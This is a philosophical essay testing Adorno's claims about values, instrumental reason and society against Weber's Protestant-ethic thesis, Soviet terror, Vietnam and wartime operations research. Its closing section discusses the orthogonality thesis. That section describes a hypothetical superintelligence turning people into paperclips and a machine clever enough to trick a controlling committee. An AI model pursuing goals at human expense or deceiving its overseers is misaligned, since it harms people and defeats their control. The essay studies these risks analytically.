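Adorno has shown that some values belong to inquiry itself, but he needs another argument to reach moral or political ones. He makes one of several attempts in his reply to Popper, where he says that only someone who can conceive of a different society will experience the existing one as a problem, and that knowledge of society can only take shape around a conception of the just society. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. A plantation owner who feared a slave revolt could imagine a different society, and he had good reason to study his own in order to prevent the change.

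His best attempt concerns hunger. Adorno says that as long as a society cannot produce enough for everyone, nobody can declare in the abstract that all human beings must have something to eat. But if people starve where the available wealth could feed them, he says, the demand to abolish hunger by changing the relations of production arises from the situation itself. He thinks this demand comes from analysing the situation in all its dimensions, and that the "value" people later extract from it is a poor copy.

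Albert could have accepted half of this. As Paitlová explains, he agreed with Hume that no norm follows from facts alone, but he proposed "bridge principles" that let people use facts to criticise norms. One is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Another rules out norms that presuppose things science gives us no reason to believe in, such as a duty to punish witches for a hailstorm. Adorno's remark about a society that cannot feed everyone applies the first principle.

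The other half runs in the opposite direction, from "can" to "ought". Suppose a village of 100 people used to harvest enough grain for 80 and now harvests enough for 120, but 20 villagers still go hungry. It follows that the village could feed them, but to conclude that it should, we have to add that people ought not to starve when there is food. Almost everyone believes this, which may be why the demand to feed them seems to come from the situation itself.

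Adorno offers an account of society's purpose in place of the missing premise. He describes society as an arrangement for human self-preservation, which aims to keep people alive in a way that matches its powers. Without that aim, he says, any social arrangement would be absurd. On this view, a village that lets people starve while its barn is full fails at its purpose as a village.

But people made knives to cut things, whereas nobody designed the village, and the villagers want different things from it. The landowner who keeps the barn locked until the price rises may think the village works very well, because it preserves him. Most of us would say he acts wrongly, but he need not be mistaken about the harvest, the number of hungry people or what would happen if he opened the door. He can also value truth, relevance and precision as much as any scientist, since he loses money whenever he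 miscounts the grain.

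## Weber's study of Protestantism and capitalism: whether motives affect findings

Adorno thinks that Weber hoped for a particular answer, and that this hope shaped his most famous book, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. A historian with such a hope may go decades without being harmed by his mistakes, unlike the landowner with the locked barn, who counts his grain honestly because a miscount would harm him.

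Weber published *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* in 1904 and 1905 as two long articles in the journal he edited. He wanted to explain how people came to regard earning money as a duty. In one of his examples, a farm hand earns 2.50 marks a day by mowing two and a half acres at 1 mark an acre. His employer raises the rate to 1.25 marks, hoping to bring in the harvest faster. The man now mows only two acres, because that gives him the 2.50 marks he is used to. Capitalism needs people who would mow a third acre to earn more.

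Weber traced this attitude to the Reformation. The economists Becker and Woessmann summarise his argument in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009). Luther's translation of the Bible gave *Beruf*, the German word for an occupation, the sense of a task set by God, so ordinary work became a moral duty. Calvinists also believed that God had already decided whom to save, and they came to see success in their work as a sign that they were among the chosen. Weber thought that because they disapproved of luxury, they saved their profits and put them back into the business.

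### Weber against Marx

Marx held that a society's religion, law and ideas (the superstructure) rest on the way it produces its goods (the base). Adorno says that one would have to be completely blind to separate Weber's argument from his wish to refute Marx's view. Weber would have admitted that he chose his question because of this wish. But Adorno says the wish also affected what Weber paid attention to and which material he chose, and kept him from asking about the economic origins of the religious ideas that, in Weber's account, produced capitalism.

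Much of this fits Weber's text. Weber compared Florence in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries with the backwoods of eighteenth-century Pennsylvania. Florence was the financial centre of its time, but people there at best tolerated the pursuit of profit. Benjamin Franklin preached moneymaking as a duty in Pennsylvania, where money was so scarce that trade was close to barter. Weber said it would be nonsense to call Franklin's morals a reflection of material conditions. The comparison is awkward for a Marxist. Someone with the opposite motive might have chosen Antwerp, which was already rich when many of its merchants turned Calvinist.

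Weber rejected as foolish the idea that capitalism was simply a product of the Reformation. At the end of his study, he said he did not want to replace a one-sided materialist account of history with an equally one-sided account based on ideas. He thought either could be useful as preparation for an inquiry, but neither served historical truth if offered as its conclusion. He added that the influence of social and economic conditions on Protestant asceticism still needed to be investigated.

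Adorno is right that Weber's book leaves out the economic origins of Protestant beliefs, but he should have mentioned that Weber pointed out the gap himself. Weber also wrote a good deal in his later studies of religion about which classes took up which beliefs. His motive probably influenced where he began his account. Suppose that trade made some towns rich, that rich towns favoured Calvinism, and that Calvinists saved more than other people. Weber would begin with Calvinism and a Marxist with trade, and neither would have said anything false about the steps he described.

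The gap matters more if the merchants of Antwerp were just as thrifty before they became Calvinists, because Weber would then have mistaken an effect for a cause. Adorno's complaint about Weber's motive therefore includes an ordinary objection about evidence, which anyone can investigate without knowing what Weber thought of Marx.

### Origin and validity

Weber's dislike of Marxism is a reason to check his thesis, but not to think it false. When a used-car dealer says the brakes are sound, a buyer who knows nothing about brakes has reason to distrust him because he wants to sell the car, but a mechanic can ignore his motives and inspect the brakes. If motives alone could discredit a finding, Adorno's sympathy for Marx would discredit his charge against Weber.

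Adorno accepts most of this. He writes that the validity of knowledge is "certainly largely independent of its origin", and recalls that he and Popper both criticised the sociology of knowledge, which studies how people's beliefs depend on their social position. He argues that nobody could study false consciousness without a concept of true consciousness. But he also says that we cannot separate origin and validity without contradiction, because how knowledge arose permanently affects it.

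On the next page, Adorno says we must distinguish origin from validity in particular acts of knowledge and particular disciplines, but that the two are inseparable in questions of "constitution", a Kantian term for how something becomes an object of knowledge in the first place. Weber's book is a study in a particular discipline, so by Adorno's own rule its motive cannot refute it. Adorno does not say outright that the motive refutes the book, but he also does not discuss whether Calvinists really saved more.

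In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly distinguished the context in which someone discovers a hypothesis from the context in which people justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves. On Reichenbach's view, Weber's quarrel with Marx would likewise be irrelevant to whether Weber's thesis is justified.

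Adorno adds that the standards of justification have an origin too. He thinks people developed scientific methods to control nature, and that these methods leave out whatever does not suit that purpose. Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, had called it a stroke of luck that logic and mathematics apply to reality. Adorno denies that this is luck. He says the order scientists find in reality simply mirrors their own reason.

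This goes too far as a claim about science in general. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than they had calculated from Newton's laws. If reality only mirrored their methods, they could not have found this discrepancy.

Adorno's point is more plausible for social statistics. Historians can usually test a claim about a whole population only with the data officials chose to collect, and officials had their own reasons for collecting it. In 1871 Prussian census-takers asked for the first time whether people could read and write, but they did not ask whether people felt guilty about being idle.

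### Prussian counties and German cities

Weber's statistical evidence was limited. He relied on figures his student Martin Offenbacher had collected in Baden, which showed that Protestants were more likely than Catholics to attend schools that prepared them for technical and commercial jobs. In 1957 the Swedish economic historian Kurt Samuelsson, who rejected Weber's thesis, noticed that one row of percentages added up to 109 because 59 had been written as 69. The mistake favoured Weber's thesis, and he might have checked the row more carefully if it had gone against him. But anyone could repeat Samuelsson's addition, whatever their opinion of Protestants. According to Becker and Woessmann, a 1997 reanalysis found further shortcomings in the data but still found a difference between the denominations.

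Becker and Woessmann proposed a rival explanation for Protestant prosperity. Luther wanted all Christians to read the Bible for themselves, so Protestants built schools, and reading later proved useful in business. Becker and Woessmann used the 1871 census of 452 Prussian counties, along with tax and employment figures from the following years. In a simple comparison, literacy was 8 percentage points higher in entirely Protestant counties than in entirely Catholic ones.

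Such a comparison does not address the gap that Adorno noticed, since economic conditions might have influenced which places became Protestant. Becker and Woessmann therefore used the fact that Protestantism had spread roughly in circles from Wittenberg, where Luther taught. The Protestant share of the population fell by 9.5 percentage points for every 100 kilometres from the town. They found no sign that places near Wittenberg had been more advanced before the Reformation, with more universities or larger towns, for example. They estimated the effects of religion using only the differences in the Protestant share that distance from Wittenberg predicts.

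By this method, Protestantism raised literacy by 18.9 percentage points, income tax payments by 0.59 marks per person (the average was about 2 marks), and the pay of male elementary school teachers by 10.5 per cent. In the data, an 18.9-point difference in literacy was associated with a difference of about 0.46 marks in tax per person. That leaves 0.13 marks for everything else, including any work ethic. But the margin of error is wide enough that the remainder could be zero or could be more than half a mark, and a work ethic may still have contributed.

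These effects are larger than the ones Becker and Woessmann found by comparing the counties directly. They infer that poorer places were more likely to turn Protestant, perhaps because rich ones gained more from the Catholic hierarchy. If so, economic conditions influenced religion, as a Marxist would expect. But that influence would have made the Protestant advantage look smaller than it was, so it cannot explain the advantage.

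Edwards (2017), in *Did Protestantism Promote Economic Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, reanalysed the data and rejected the explanation. He argues that if distance from Wittenberg were a sound basis for the estimates, subtracting an assumed effect of literacy should not change the effect of Protestantism. This argument seems mistaken. If Protestants became richer because they could read, subtracting what reading contributed should shrink the effect.

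His objection about regions is better. Distance from Wittenberg also indicates where in Prussia a county lies, and some regions industrialised faster than others for reasons unrelated to Luther, such as coal in the Ruhr. Edwards accounted for regional differences and used figures on earlier schooling to isolate the effect of literacy. He found that Protestantism had raised literacy only slightly, and that the evidence did not support literacy as the main reason for Protestant prosperity.

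Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, covered a much longer period, following the populations of 272 German cities from 1300 to 1900 on the assumption that cities grew where business did well. From 1555, German rulers could impose their own denomination on their subjects, so most people did not choose to be Protestant. Comparing the cities before and after the Reformation, he found that Protestantism made a city only about 2 per cent larger, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The final version, Cantoni (2015), also reports no effect on growth. The 21 Calvinist cities did no better than the others, which counts against Weber in particular because his argument depends more on Calvin than on Luther.

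Cantoni regards his estimate as precise, but it does not rule out that Protestant cities were between 22 and 49 per cent larger, depending on the year. He calculates that this could reflect a productivity difference of 11 to 22 per cent. The 10.5 per cent difference in teachers' pay in Prussia is no larger, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cantoni adds that most of the Prussian counties were rural, whereas literacy was already fairly high in Catholic cities before 1800.

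These economists could test Weber's thesis without sharing his view of Marx. They had preferences too. Woessmann, an economist of education, may well have hoped that schools would matter. But he and Becker had put their data online, which allowed Edwards to use it against them.

### What the tests leave out

None of the figures in these studies measures a work ethic. A comment that borrows the title of the 2009 paper, *Was Weber Wrong?*, points out that the literacy explanation leaves open whether Protestants had a distinctive work ethic. Farm hands who mow an extra acre and farm hands who can read a manual may pay the same income tax, so tax figures may not distinguish hard work from literacy.

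The Prussian figures also come from the wrong period for testing Weber's main argument. He was mainly interested in how the capitalist attitude began, and he thought capitalism no longer needed religious support once it was established. Becker and Woessmann acknowledge the controversy over what he meant, and say they are testing the common interpretation, a general link between Protestantism and economic progress. If they had found no link in the 1870s, Weber could still have been right about the seventeenth century. To test his claim about that period, historians would need account books and wills from Puritan families and from non-Puritan neighbours in the same trades.

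The choice of variables can also change the answer. Most Poles in Prussia were Catholic, so a comparison of denominations is partly a comparison of nationalities. Becker and Woessmann adjusted for three provinces that they classed as mainly Polish-speaking, and still found that Protestants were more literate. But in 2020 the economic historians Felix Kersting, Iris Wohnsiedler and Nikolaus Wolf took nationality itself into account. They found that incomes, savings and literacy differed between Germans and Poles, not between Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that discrimination against Poles was the reason. Weber could have thought of this himself, because in a nationalist lecture of 1895 he had used denomination as a guide to nationality in West Prussia.

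Adorno could fairly claim this as support. Researchers can't test a variable they haven't thought of, and their interests influence what they think of, so a motive can determine how long a mistake lasts. But Kersting and his colleagues found the problem by comparing Germans with Poles, and a study of Weber's nationalism alone would not have shown that the comparison mattered.

Economists who test Weber's thesis with data on taxes and city sizes also assume that prosperity is what needs explaining. Weber was concerned with what capitalism does to people as well. He wrote at the end of the book that the Puritans wanted to work in a calling, whereas we have to, and that the care for worldly goods had become a shell as hard as steel. The economists have reduced his book to a hypothesis about growth. Adorno would say that this results from their categories, because they have figures for income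 but none for the compulsion Weber described.

But the two economists who had studied Prussian literacy also used the same counties and distances from Wittenberg in a 2018 paper on suicide. They found that Protestantism had substantially raised the suicide rate, although the objection about regions may apply to that result too.

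## Military planning and terror: whether means can be rational without their ends

In his introduction, Adorno reuses Weber's image of a shell as hard as steel, this time enclosing science. The more rigid science becomes inside it, he writes, the more knowledge has to take refuge in what scientists dismiss as pre-scientific. He thinks scientists have perfected their methods and lost sight of what the methods are for. Generals and civil servants can make the same mistake, so this is the closest he comes in the introduction to a claim about reason in general.

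He supports the claim with a conceptual argument, that nobody can make sense of a means without an end, and an empirical one, that people who think only about means become worse at finding them. He does not distinguish the two, though either could be true if the other were false.

### Subjective and objective reason

The background is Horkheimer's (1947) distinction, in *Eclipse of Reason*, between two ideas of reason. One of them, subjective reason, is the ability to calculate probabilities and so fit the right means to a given end. People who recognise no other kind can compare two ends only if both serve a third. A farmer can choose between wheat and barley by asking which brings in more money, but if he wants both money and leisure for their own sakes, he cannot use subjective reason to decide which to prefer.

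Objective reason also judges ends. Horkheimer attributes this idea to Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They thought the world had a reasonable order, and that a man's life was reasonable to the degree that it harmonized with that order. Horkheimer says both aspects of reason were present from the beginning. Critical thinking dissolved superstition, but in time it also dissolved the belief that justice or equality had any basis in reason. Reason then became an instrument, which is why he and Adorno speak of instrumental reason.

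Horkheimer worried about the political consequences of subjective reason. If powerful groups find it useful to abolish majority rule and have a real chance of success, subjective reason gives no grounds for objecting, and by that standard they would be foolish not to try. He thought Weber's pessimism about rational insight into ends had helped bring this situation about. Habermas later made the related charge that value freedom leaves ends to arbitrary decision.

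Horkheimer is right that someone who accepts only subjective reason has little to say to a successful dictator. But needing a better answer doesn't mean that reason can supply one. The older view didn't reliably protect people either, since Aristotle concluded from his account of nature that some people are natural slaves. Horkheimer himself admits that the old concepts sound mythological today. Adorno therefore can't simply return to them, and instead looks for the end within the means.

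### What an instrument is for

Adorno says that the methods of science are instruments for answering questions that come from outside science and point beyond it. An instrument is by definition for some purpose, so scientists who ignore that purpose and treat science as an end in itself contradict its role as an instrument. He adds that society demands this of them.

A hospital target illustrates his point. Suppose a hospital promises to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and its managers keep patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock does not start. They meet the target, but the patients wait as long as before. The managers contradict themselves, because they still claim that the target exists for the patients' sake. If they had only wanted the bonus for meeting it, keeping patients in ambulances would be a sensible way to get it, and we would have to criticise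 the managers for something other than inconsistency.

People can also give up the original purpose of an activity without contradiction. They once sailed to get somewhere, and many now sail for pleasure. Adorno has to explain why scientists cannot do the same. He answers that collecting facts is only a means to theory, and that without theory nobody could say why the research was done.

Popper would have agreed, since he complained in his review of the German volume that more and more doctoral candidates learned techniques of measurement and not the tradition of questioning. He wrote that if the specialists won, it would be a spiritual catastrophe with consequences comparable to those of nuclear armament. But the purpose he and Adorno both wanted scientists to remember was understanding, which is on Popper's list of scientific values and does not determine what anyone should do with the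 results.

The larger difficulty is that a means implies some end, but the end need not be good. A lock pick is for opening locks, whether a locksmith or a burglar holds it. Although every means has an end, there also need not be a single end that all means serve, and Adorno needs such an end to call a whole society irrational.

### Terror that functions

Adorno calls this end the preservation and satisfaction of mankind, the same purpose he gave society when he discussed avoidable hunger. Because modern society does less for people than its technical means would now allow, he concludes that a society can function and still be contradictory. *Negative freedom or integrated domination* treats this idea as the basis of his form of critique.

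Adorno's extreme case is terror. "Endless terror can also function," he writes, but he thinks that functioning as an end in itself, separated from why it functions, is as much a contradiction as any in logic. He also thinks a science that didn't address this contradiction would be irrational. He gives no example, so testing the idea requires examples from elsewhere.

In July 1937 the head of the Soviet secret police ordered his officers to shoot about 76,000 supposed enemies and send 193,000 to camps, with quotas for each region. Officers who could not find so many enemies extracted false confessions. Some arrested whoever was at hand, aiming to meet the quota rather than to find enemies, and many officers asked Moscow for higher quotas. By November 1938, when the operation ended, they had shot more than 380,000 people under this order alone.

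Adorno's description fits this case well. The declared purpose was to make the state safe, yet the wider terror of those years also killed three of the army's five marshals. A historian can point out this contradiction without breaking Weber's rule, since she is only comparing the result with the stated aim. But if Stalin mainly wanted to make sure nobody could challenge him, the terror served its purpose, because he remained in power until he died in 1953.

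Ancient Sparta is harder for Adorno to explain. According to Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, the Spartan magistrates declared war every year on the helots, a subject people who farmed the citizens' land, so that killing them would bring no religious guilt. The Spartans held the helots down for centuries and lived on the food they grew, so the terror never lost its connection to its purpose.

Adorno would answer that the goal of society is to preserve mankind, including helots. A Spartan could reply, like the landowner with the locked barn, that his society preserved the people it was for. To show that the Spartan is wrong, Adorno again needs a moral premise, that helots matter as much as Spartans.

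A defender might say that since the invention of nuclear weapons, no society can preserve itself without caring about the survival of all the others. That is a good reason not to start a nuclear war, but it does not protect people whom a state can oppress without danger to itself.

### American calculation in Vietnam

Adorno's empirical argument begins with a professor who tells his students they are there to do research, not to think. Adorno thinks such training destroys what he calls fantasy, the ability to conceive of what does not yet exist. He means a disciplined use of the imagination that goes beyond the facts at hand, not free invention. People who have lost it are helpless when something happens that their schemes did not cover.

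Adorno partly blames this kind of thinking for the Americans' difficulties in Vietnam. He says that bureaucratic generals followed a strategy of calculation and could not anticipate the tactics of Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's defence minister, because those tactics were irrational by the generals' norms. In his view, war had become scientific management, which resulted in "military disadvantage".

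The Vietnam War provides a good deal of evidence for this. William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces from 1964 to 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost more soldiers than it could replace. His army therefore measured progress by counting bodies, which gave officers who wanted promotion a reason to inflate the count. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had held commands in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that the body count was often inflated, and only 2 per cent thought it a valid measure. Almost 70 per cent had been uncertain of the war's objectives, which is very close to what Adorno suspected.

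Similarly, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found in a 2018 study that American bombing in Vietnam increased the activity of the communist Viet Cong, the opposite of what the planners wanted. American officials had a computer turn reports on each hamlet into a security grade, which influenced where bombs fell. Because of rounding, two hamlets with almost the same score could get different grades, so Dell and Querubin could compare places that differed mainly in how heavily the Americans bombed them.

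Yet some of the war's sharpest critics were quantitative analysts. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, an economist who ran the Pentagon's office of systems analysis, told the secretary of defence that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90 per cent of company-sized fights. The enemy could therefore decide how many men to lose, and could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the Americans sent. At that rate it would lose about 104,000 men a year, while some 200,000 reached military age each year in North Vietnam alone. Anyone could have worked out from these figures that the Americans could not reach the crossover point, where enemy losses would exceed replacements.

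The Tet offensive of January 1968 is the obvious example of tactics that surprised the Americans. The communists attacked more than 100 towns and cities while Westmoreland was expecting the main blow at the remote base at Khe Sanh. But about three weeks earlier another American general, Frederick Weyand, had noticed unusual radio traffic and got permission to move troops back towards Saigon. The planners in Hanoi also miscalculated, hoping for a popular uprising in the South that never came. The tactics were not really Giap's either, though Adorno could hardly have known this in 1969. The historian Lien-Hang Nguyen recounts in *Hanoi's War* (2012) that Giap had opposed the plan and was abroad when the attack began.

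Enthoven's analysts probably needed imagination to ask who had started the fights, but they used it to find out whether a strategy would win the war, and they did not have to ask whether the war was just. Adorno too readily infers a lack of concern for ends from a lack of imagination. A planner can be highly imaginative about means while taking his ends as given, or can care deeply about ends and still be unimaginative. The commanders in Hanoi were more flexible than Westmoreland, and they used this flexibility to pursue victory even as hundreds of thousands of their own soldiers died.

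Vietnam supports the narrower claim that people who measure their success by a substitute, such as body counts, and forget the aim it stood for will often fail to achieve that aim. A general can correct this by remembering the aim, whether or not it is a good one.

### Convoys and questionnaires

Narrow calculation about means often succeeded in the Second World War, which is evidence against the claim that thinking only about means generally makes people worse at finding them. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues at the British Admiralty took the goal of protecting merchant ships crossing the Atlantic as given and found a better means to it. They studied past losses. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships had averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them, while larger convoys had averaged 54 and lost 1.1 per cent. Submarines had therefore sunk no more ships per large convoy (0.6)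 than per small one (0.8). Sending the same ships in fewer, larger convoys would save many of them, although the navy had believed that smaller convoys were safer.

Horkheimer had already made a version of Adorno's claim in 1947. He wrote that subjective reason loses its "power to discover" and compared it to a razor blade sharpened too often. The claim is more plausible for discovery than for routine tasks. Adorno's example is the F-scale, a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. He doubts that anyone could have introduced it by following the rules of a Guttman scale from the start. Under those rules, anyone who agrees with a strong statement should also agree with all the weaker ones.

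Adorno may well be right that strict rules at the beginning would have stopped the F-scale research. The later critics who reversed the scale's statements show that strict rules are useful afterwards. Albert rejected the charge that critical rationalists prohibited fantasy, with good reason, since Popper's method begins with bold guesses. Both sides agreed that discovery takes imagination. Neither the F-scale nor the convoys bear on whether an imaginative scientist must also have good ends, so the two sides had no reason to disagree about that.

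### Calculation in the service of murder

Adorno had earlier written with Horkheimer as if instrumental reason were terrifyingly effective. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written in American exile and published in its final form in 1947, they tried to explain why the progress of reason had ended in barbarism. In the first chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they argue that enlightened thinkers distrust anything that fails the standard of calculability and utility, and that by that standard these thinkers' own ideas of human rights fare no better than the older beliefs. In a later chapter, on the Marquis de Sade, they describe reason as an organ of calculation that is neutral about ends, and credit Sade and Nietzsche with openly admitting that reason supplies no fundamental argument against murder.

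The deportation of the European Jews shows how well calculation could serve murder. The historian Raul Hilberg documented that the German railways charged for the transports by the kilometre. Children under ten travelled at half fare, those under four travelled free, and there was a group rate for 400 people or more. Competent officials fitted these trains into the timetables among military and civilian ones.

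In his wartime essay *End of Reason*, Horkheimer wrote that instrumental reason was as indispensable in modern warfare as it had always been in business. This is hard to reconcile with Adorno's later remark that scientific management loses wars. Both could be right if instrumental reason succeeds at particular tasks but fails in the long run. The twelve-year life of Hitler's state is weak evidence for this, because states with better aims have also collapsed quickly, and Hitler lost to enemies who calculated at least as well as he did.

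The book itself suggests a deeper failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno* quotes a passage on Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. Horkheimer and Adorno take him as the model of people who control themselves and nature so thoroughly that their purposes for staying alive become void. They call the outcome "the enthronement of the means as the end". This is a serious warning about what people can lose through a life of self-control, but Odysseus's method still gets him past the Sirens.

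In a passage quoted by the Institute for Social Ecology, Adorno describes perfecting the means of domination at the expense of the goal, "a rational human order", as a lack of rationality. He did not conclude that people should reason less. In the passage, "rational" has Horkheimer's objective sense, which includes a good end. The railway officials were irrational by that definition, but it does not follow that they made mistakes in their timetables or would have found any by thinking about trains for longer.

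### Knowing the bad without knowing the good

Since the idea of a means does not contain a good end, Adorno needs another standard for calling a society false. He cannot use the usual standard, a conception of the good society, because he thinks that people formed by a bad society cannot say what a good one would be like. The philosopher Freyenhagen (2024), in *Misinterpreting Negativism*, answers on his behalf that we can know the bad without knowing the good, and that this knowledge is enough to justify criticism. Someone in a burning house may not know what is outside, but he knows that burning alive is bad, which is reason enough to leave.

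Freyenhagen adds that there is a neutral state between bad and good. A doctor can cure an illness without knowing what complete well-being would be. Similarly, Adorno could know that people should not starve or be tortured, while leaving open how they would live without starvation and torture. Freyenhagen limits the claim to societies that have existed so far, since people in a better society might find out what is good for them.

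O'Connor, in *Interests without history*, objects that torture is wrong for more reasons than the pain it causes. People accept severe pain in many things they choose to do, such as running a marathon. Torture also humiliates its victims and can make them betray what they care about most. O'Connor's example is Winston Smith in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose torturers break him by making him renounce the woman he loves. To explain what they did to him, we have to know that his love and his sense of himself were good for him.

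Freyenhagen replies in *A whole lot of misery* that history teaches us what is bad for human beings, and that overcoming all these evils would give people only basic human functioning, which falls short of the good. He and O'Connor seem closer than they suppose. A surgeon who sets a broken leg has to know what a working leg can do, which is positive knowledge, as O'Connor says. But she does not need to know what the best human life is, so Freyenhagen is right that the knowledge can be modest.

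Freyenhagen acknowledges a more serious problem, which is to explain why a society that deludes people about the good would not also delude them about the bad. Adorno sometimes appeals to bodily reactions such as horror, but joy is a bodily reaction too. Freyenhagen suggests that the good may be a whole whose parts nobody can understand until people have realised it, while we can know evils one at a time. This is ingenious, but if we know nothing about the good society, we cannot tell whether overthrowing the present one would bring us closer to it, whereas people who run out of a burning house know from experience that the street is usually safer.

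Popper also thought that politicians should fight misery and not try to bring about happiness. In the 1940s he gave the simpler reason that people agree about hunger and disease much more easily than about ideals. But he reached the opposite practical conclusion to Adorno, recommending gradual reforms whose results people can compare with their expectations. His advice seems safer when we know the evils better than the alternatives.

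Whichever of them is right about politics, the standard no longer comes from the concept of an instrument. On Freyenhagen's reading, "good" and "bad" refer to the human form of life, and the torturer's error is to ignore a reason that his victim's pain gives everyone. Freyenhagen compares good and bad to colours, which exist only in relation to beings who can see them, though people can still be wrong about them. If the analogy holds, a torturer who sees nothing bad in pain has failed to perceive something real. But he may still be excellent at planning, just as a colour-blind man may be excellent at planning railway timetables.

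## A superintelligence with an arbitrary goal: four arguments from Adorno tested

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asked readers to imagine planners that, unlike even a torturer who plans well, do not eat, sleep or fear pain as people do. An artificial mind's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than people in nearly every field, might pursue the paperclip goal by turning everything within reach into paperclips, including people, even if it hated nobody.

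Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal") on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

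Bostrom deliberately wrote "intelligence" and not "rationality". The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position, because the man could still be brilliant at working out how to get what he wants. Bostrom also allowed that there may be moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, since a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He therefore does not have to accept the view Horkheimer criticised, that we cannot use reason to judge ends.

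### Possible, easy to build, likely to exist

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent mind with a goal such as making paperclips could exist. The building claim is that such a mind would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent one with another goal. The third kind of claim is a forecast about which minds will arise, for example that many will have goals that are bad for us.

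Bostrom's thesis is the possibility claim. He says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He also thought a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values, so he rejected the building claim.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that generality requires a great deal of computing. A driver who always delivers to the same ten addresses can memorise the routes, but one who might have to go anywhere needs a map and more time. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will build one machine that can serve every goal equally well. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who needs only a different machine for each goal, such as one that specialises in making paperclips.

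Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that writers on AI risk defend the possibility claim and then proceed as if they had shown a substantial chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair to writers who do this. Somebody could build a bridge out of chocolate, but that doesn't tell us how many such bridges people will build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more careful conclusion, that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expresses doubt that goals will go wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe, and points out that many known examples of machines learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems.

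Some critics reject the thesis because of what they have observed in humans. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects that anyone who accepts its "practical version" cannot regard education as a way to make people morally better. Education may do that, but pupils usually arrive at school with some sympathy for others, which a teacher can build on. Aaronson's point therefore counts against a forecast that ignores how people learn, but much less against the claim that a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal is possible.

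### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended the possibility claim by asking what its opponents have to believe. He first excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any agent to use.

If no highly intelligent machine could have the goal of making paperclips, then a society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years, enormous resources and a thorough knowledge of AI. It would fail even if a powerful being truthfully threatened to destroy everyone unless they succeeded, and promised never to switch the machine on, so that nobody had a moral reason to hold back. Armstrong adds that, on the same assumption, human society, considered as one large intelligent system, would also be unable to devote itself to paperclips, however strong the incentive, which is hard to believe given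 that humans have organized projects as large as the pyramids.

One could object that people who make paperclips under threat are trying to stay alive, so paperclips are not their final goal. Armstrong answers by putting the threat and the threatened party into one machine. One part does the planning, and the other counts the paperclips and punishes the first if there are too few. He attributes a goal to any system that reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so by his definition the whole machine has the goal of making paperclips. A critic who thinks a final goal is more than a pattern of behaviour may reject this description, but the machine would still make just as many paperclips.

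The argument is less convincing about machines that people could build. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely in their case. He also proposes that a committee could keep a superintelligence working for any goal the committee chose, but admits that this fails if the machine is clever enough to trick any group of people. He has a good reply, though, to those who expect all superintelligences to arrive at the same goals. Designers who noticed such a tendency would try to prevent it, because they want a machine that pursues their own goals.

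No published work seems to set Adorno's ideas against the orthogonality thesis, so the four arguments below are reconstructions from his premises. Among related works, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis from biology. Triple Ampersand's *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026) criticizes AI ethics as a branch of philosophy from a Marxist position, but says its question is not about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang comes closest, in an essay that treats the fear of superintelligence much as Adorno would treat an ideology.

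### The value of truth

Adorno held that valuing is part of judging, because whoever judges prefers truth to falsehood. Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

1. An intelligent agent makes judgements about the world, such as predictions.
2. To judge is to treat a true judgement as better than a false one.
3. Every intelligent agent therefore values truth.
4. So intelligence cannot go with just any final goal.

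The argument is aimed at the possibility claim. Bostrom can accept it up to the conclusion that every intelligent agent values truth. A machine that makes paperclips will ruin its wire if it is wrong about the temperature at which steel melts, so it has a reason to correct the mistake. But it values this truth as a means to making paperclips, and would not investigate who built Stonehenge unless the answer affected production. The thesis is about final goals, so to get from valuing truth to a limit on those goals, Adorno needs the further premise that an agent must value truth for its own sake, or that valuing truth brings other values with it.

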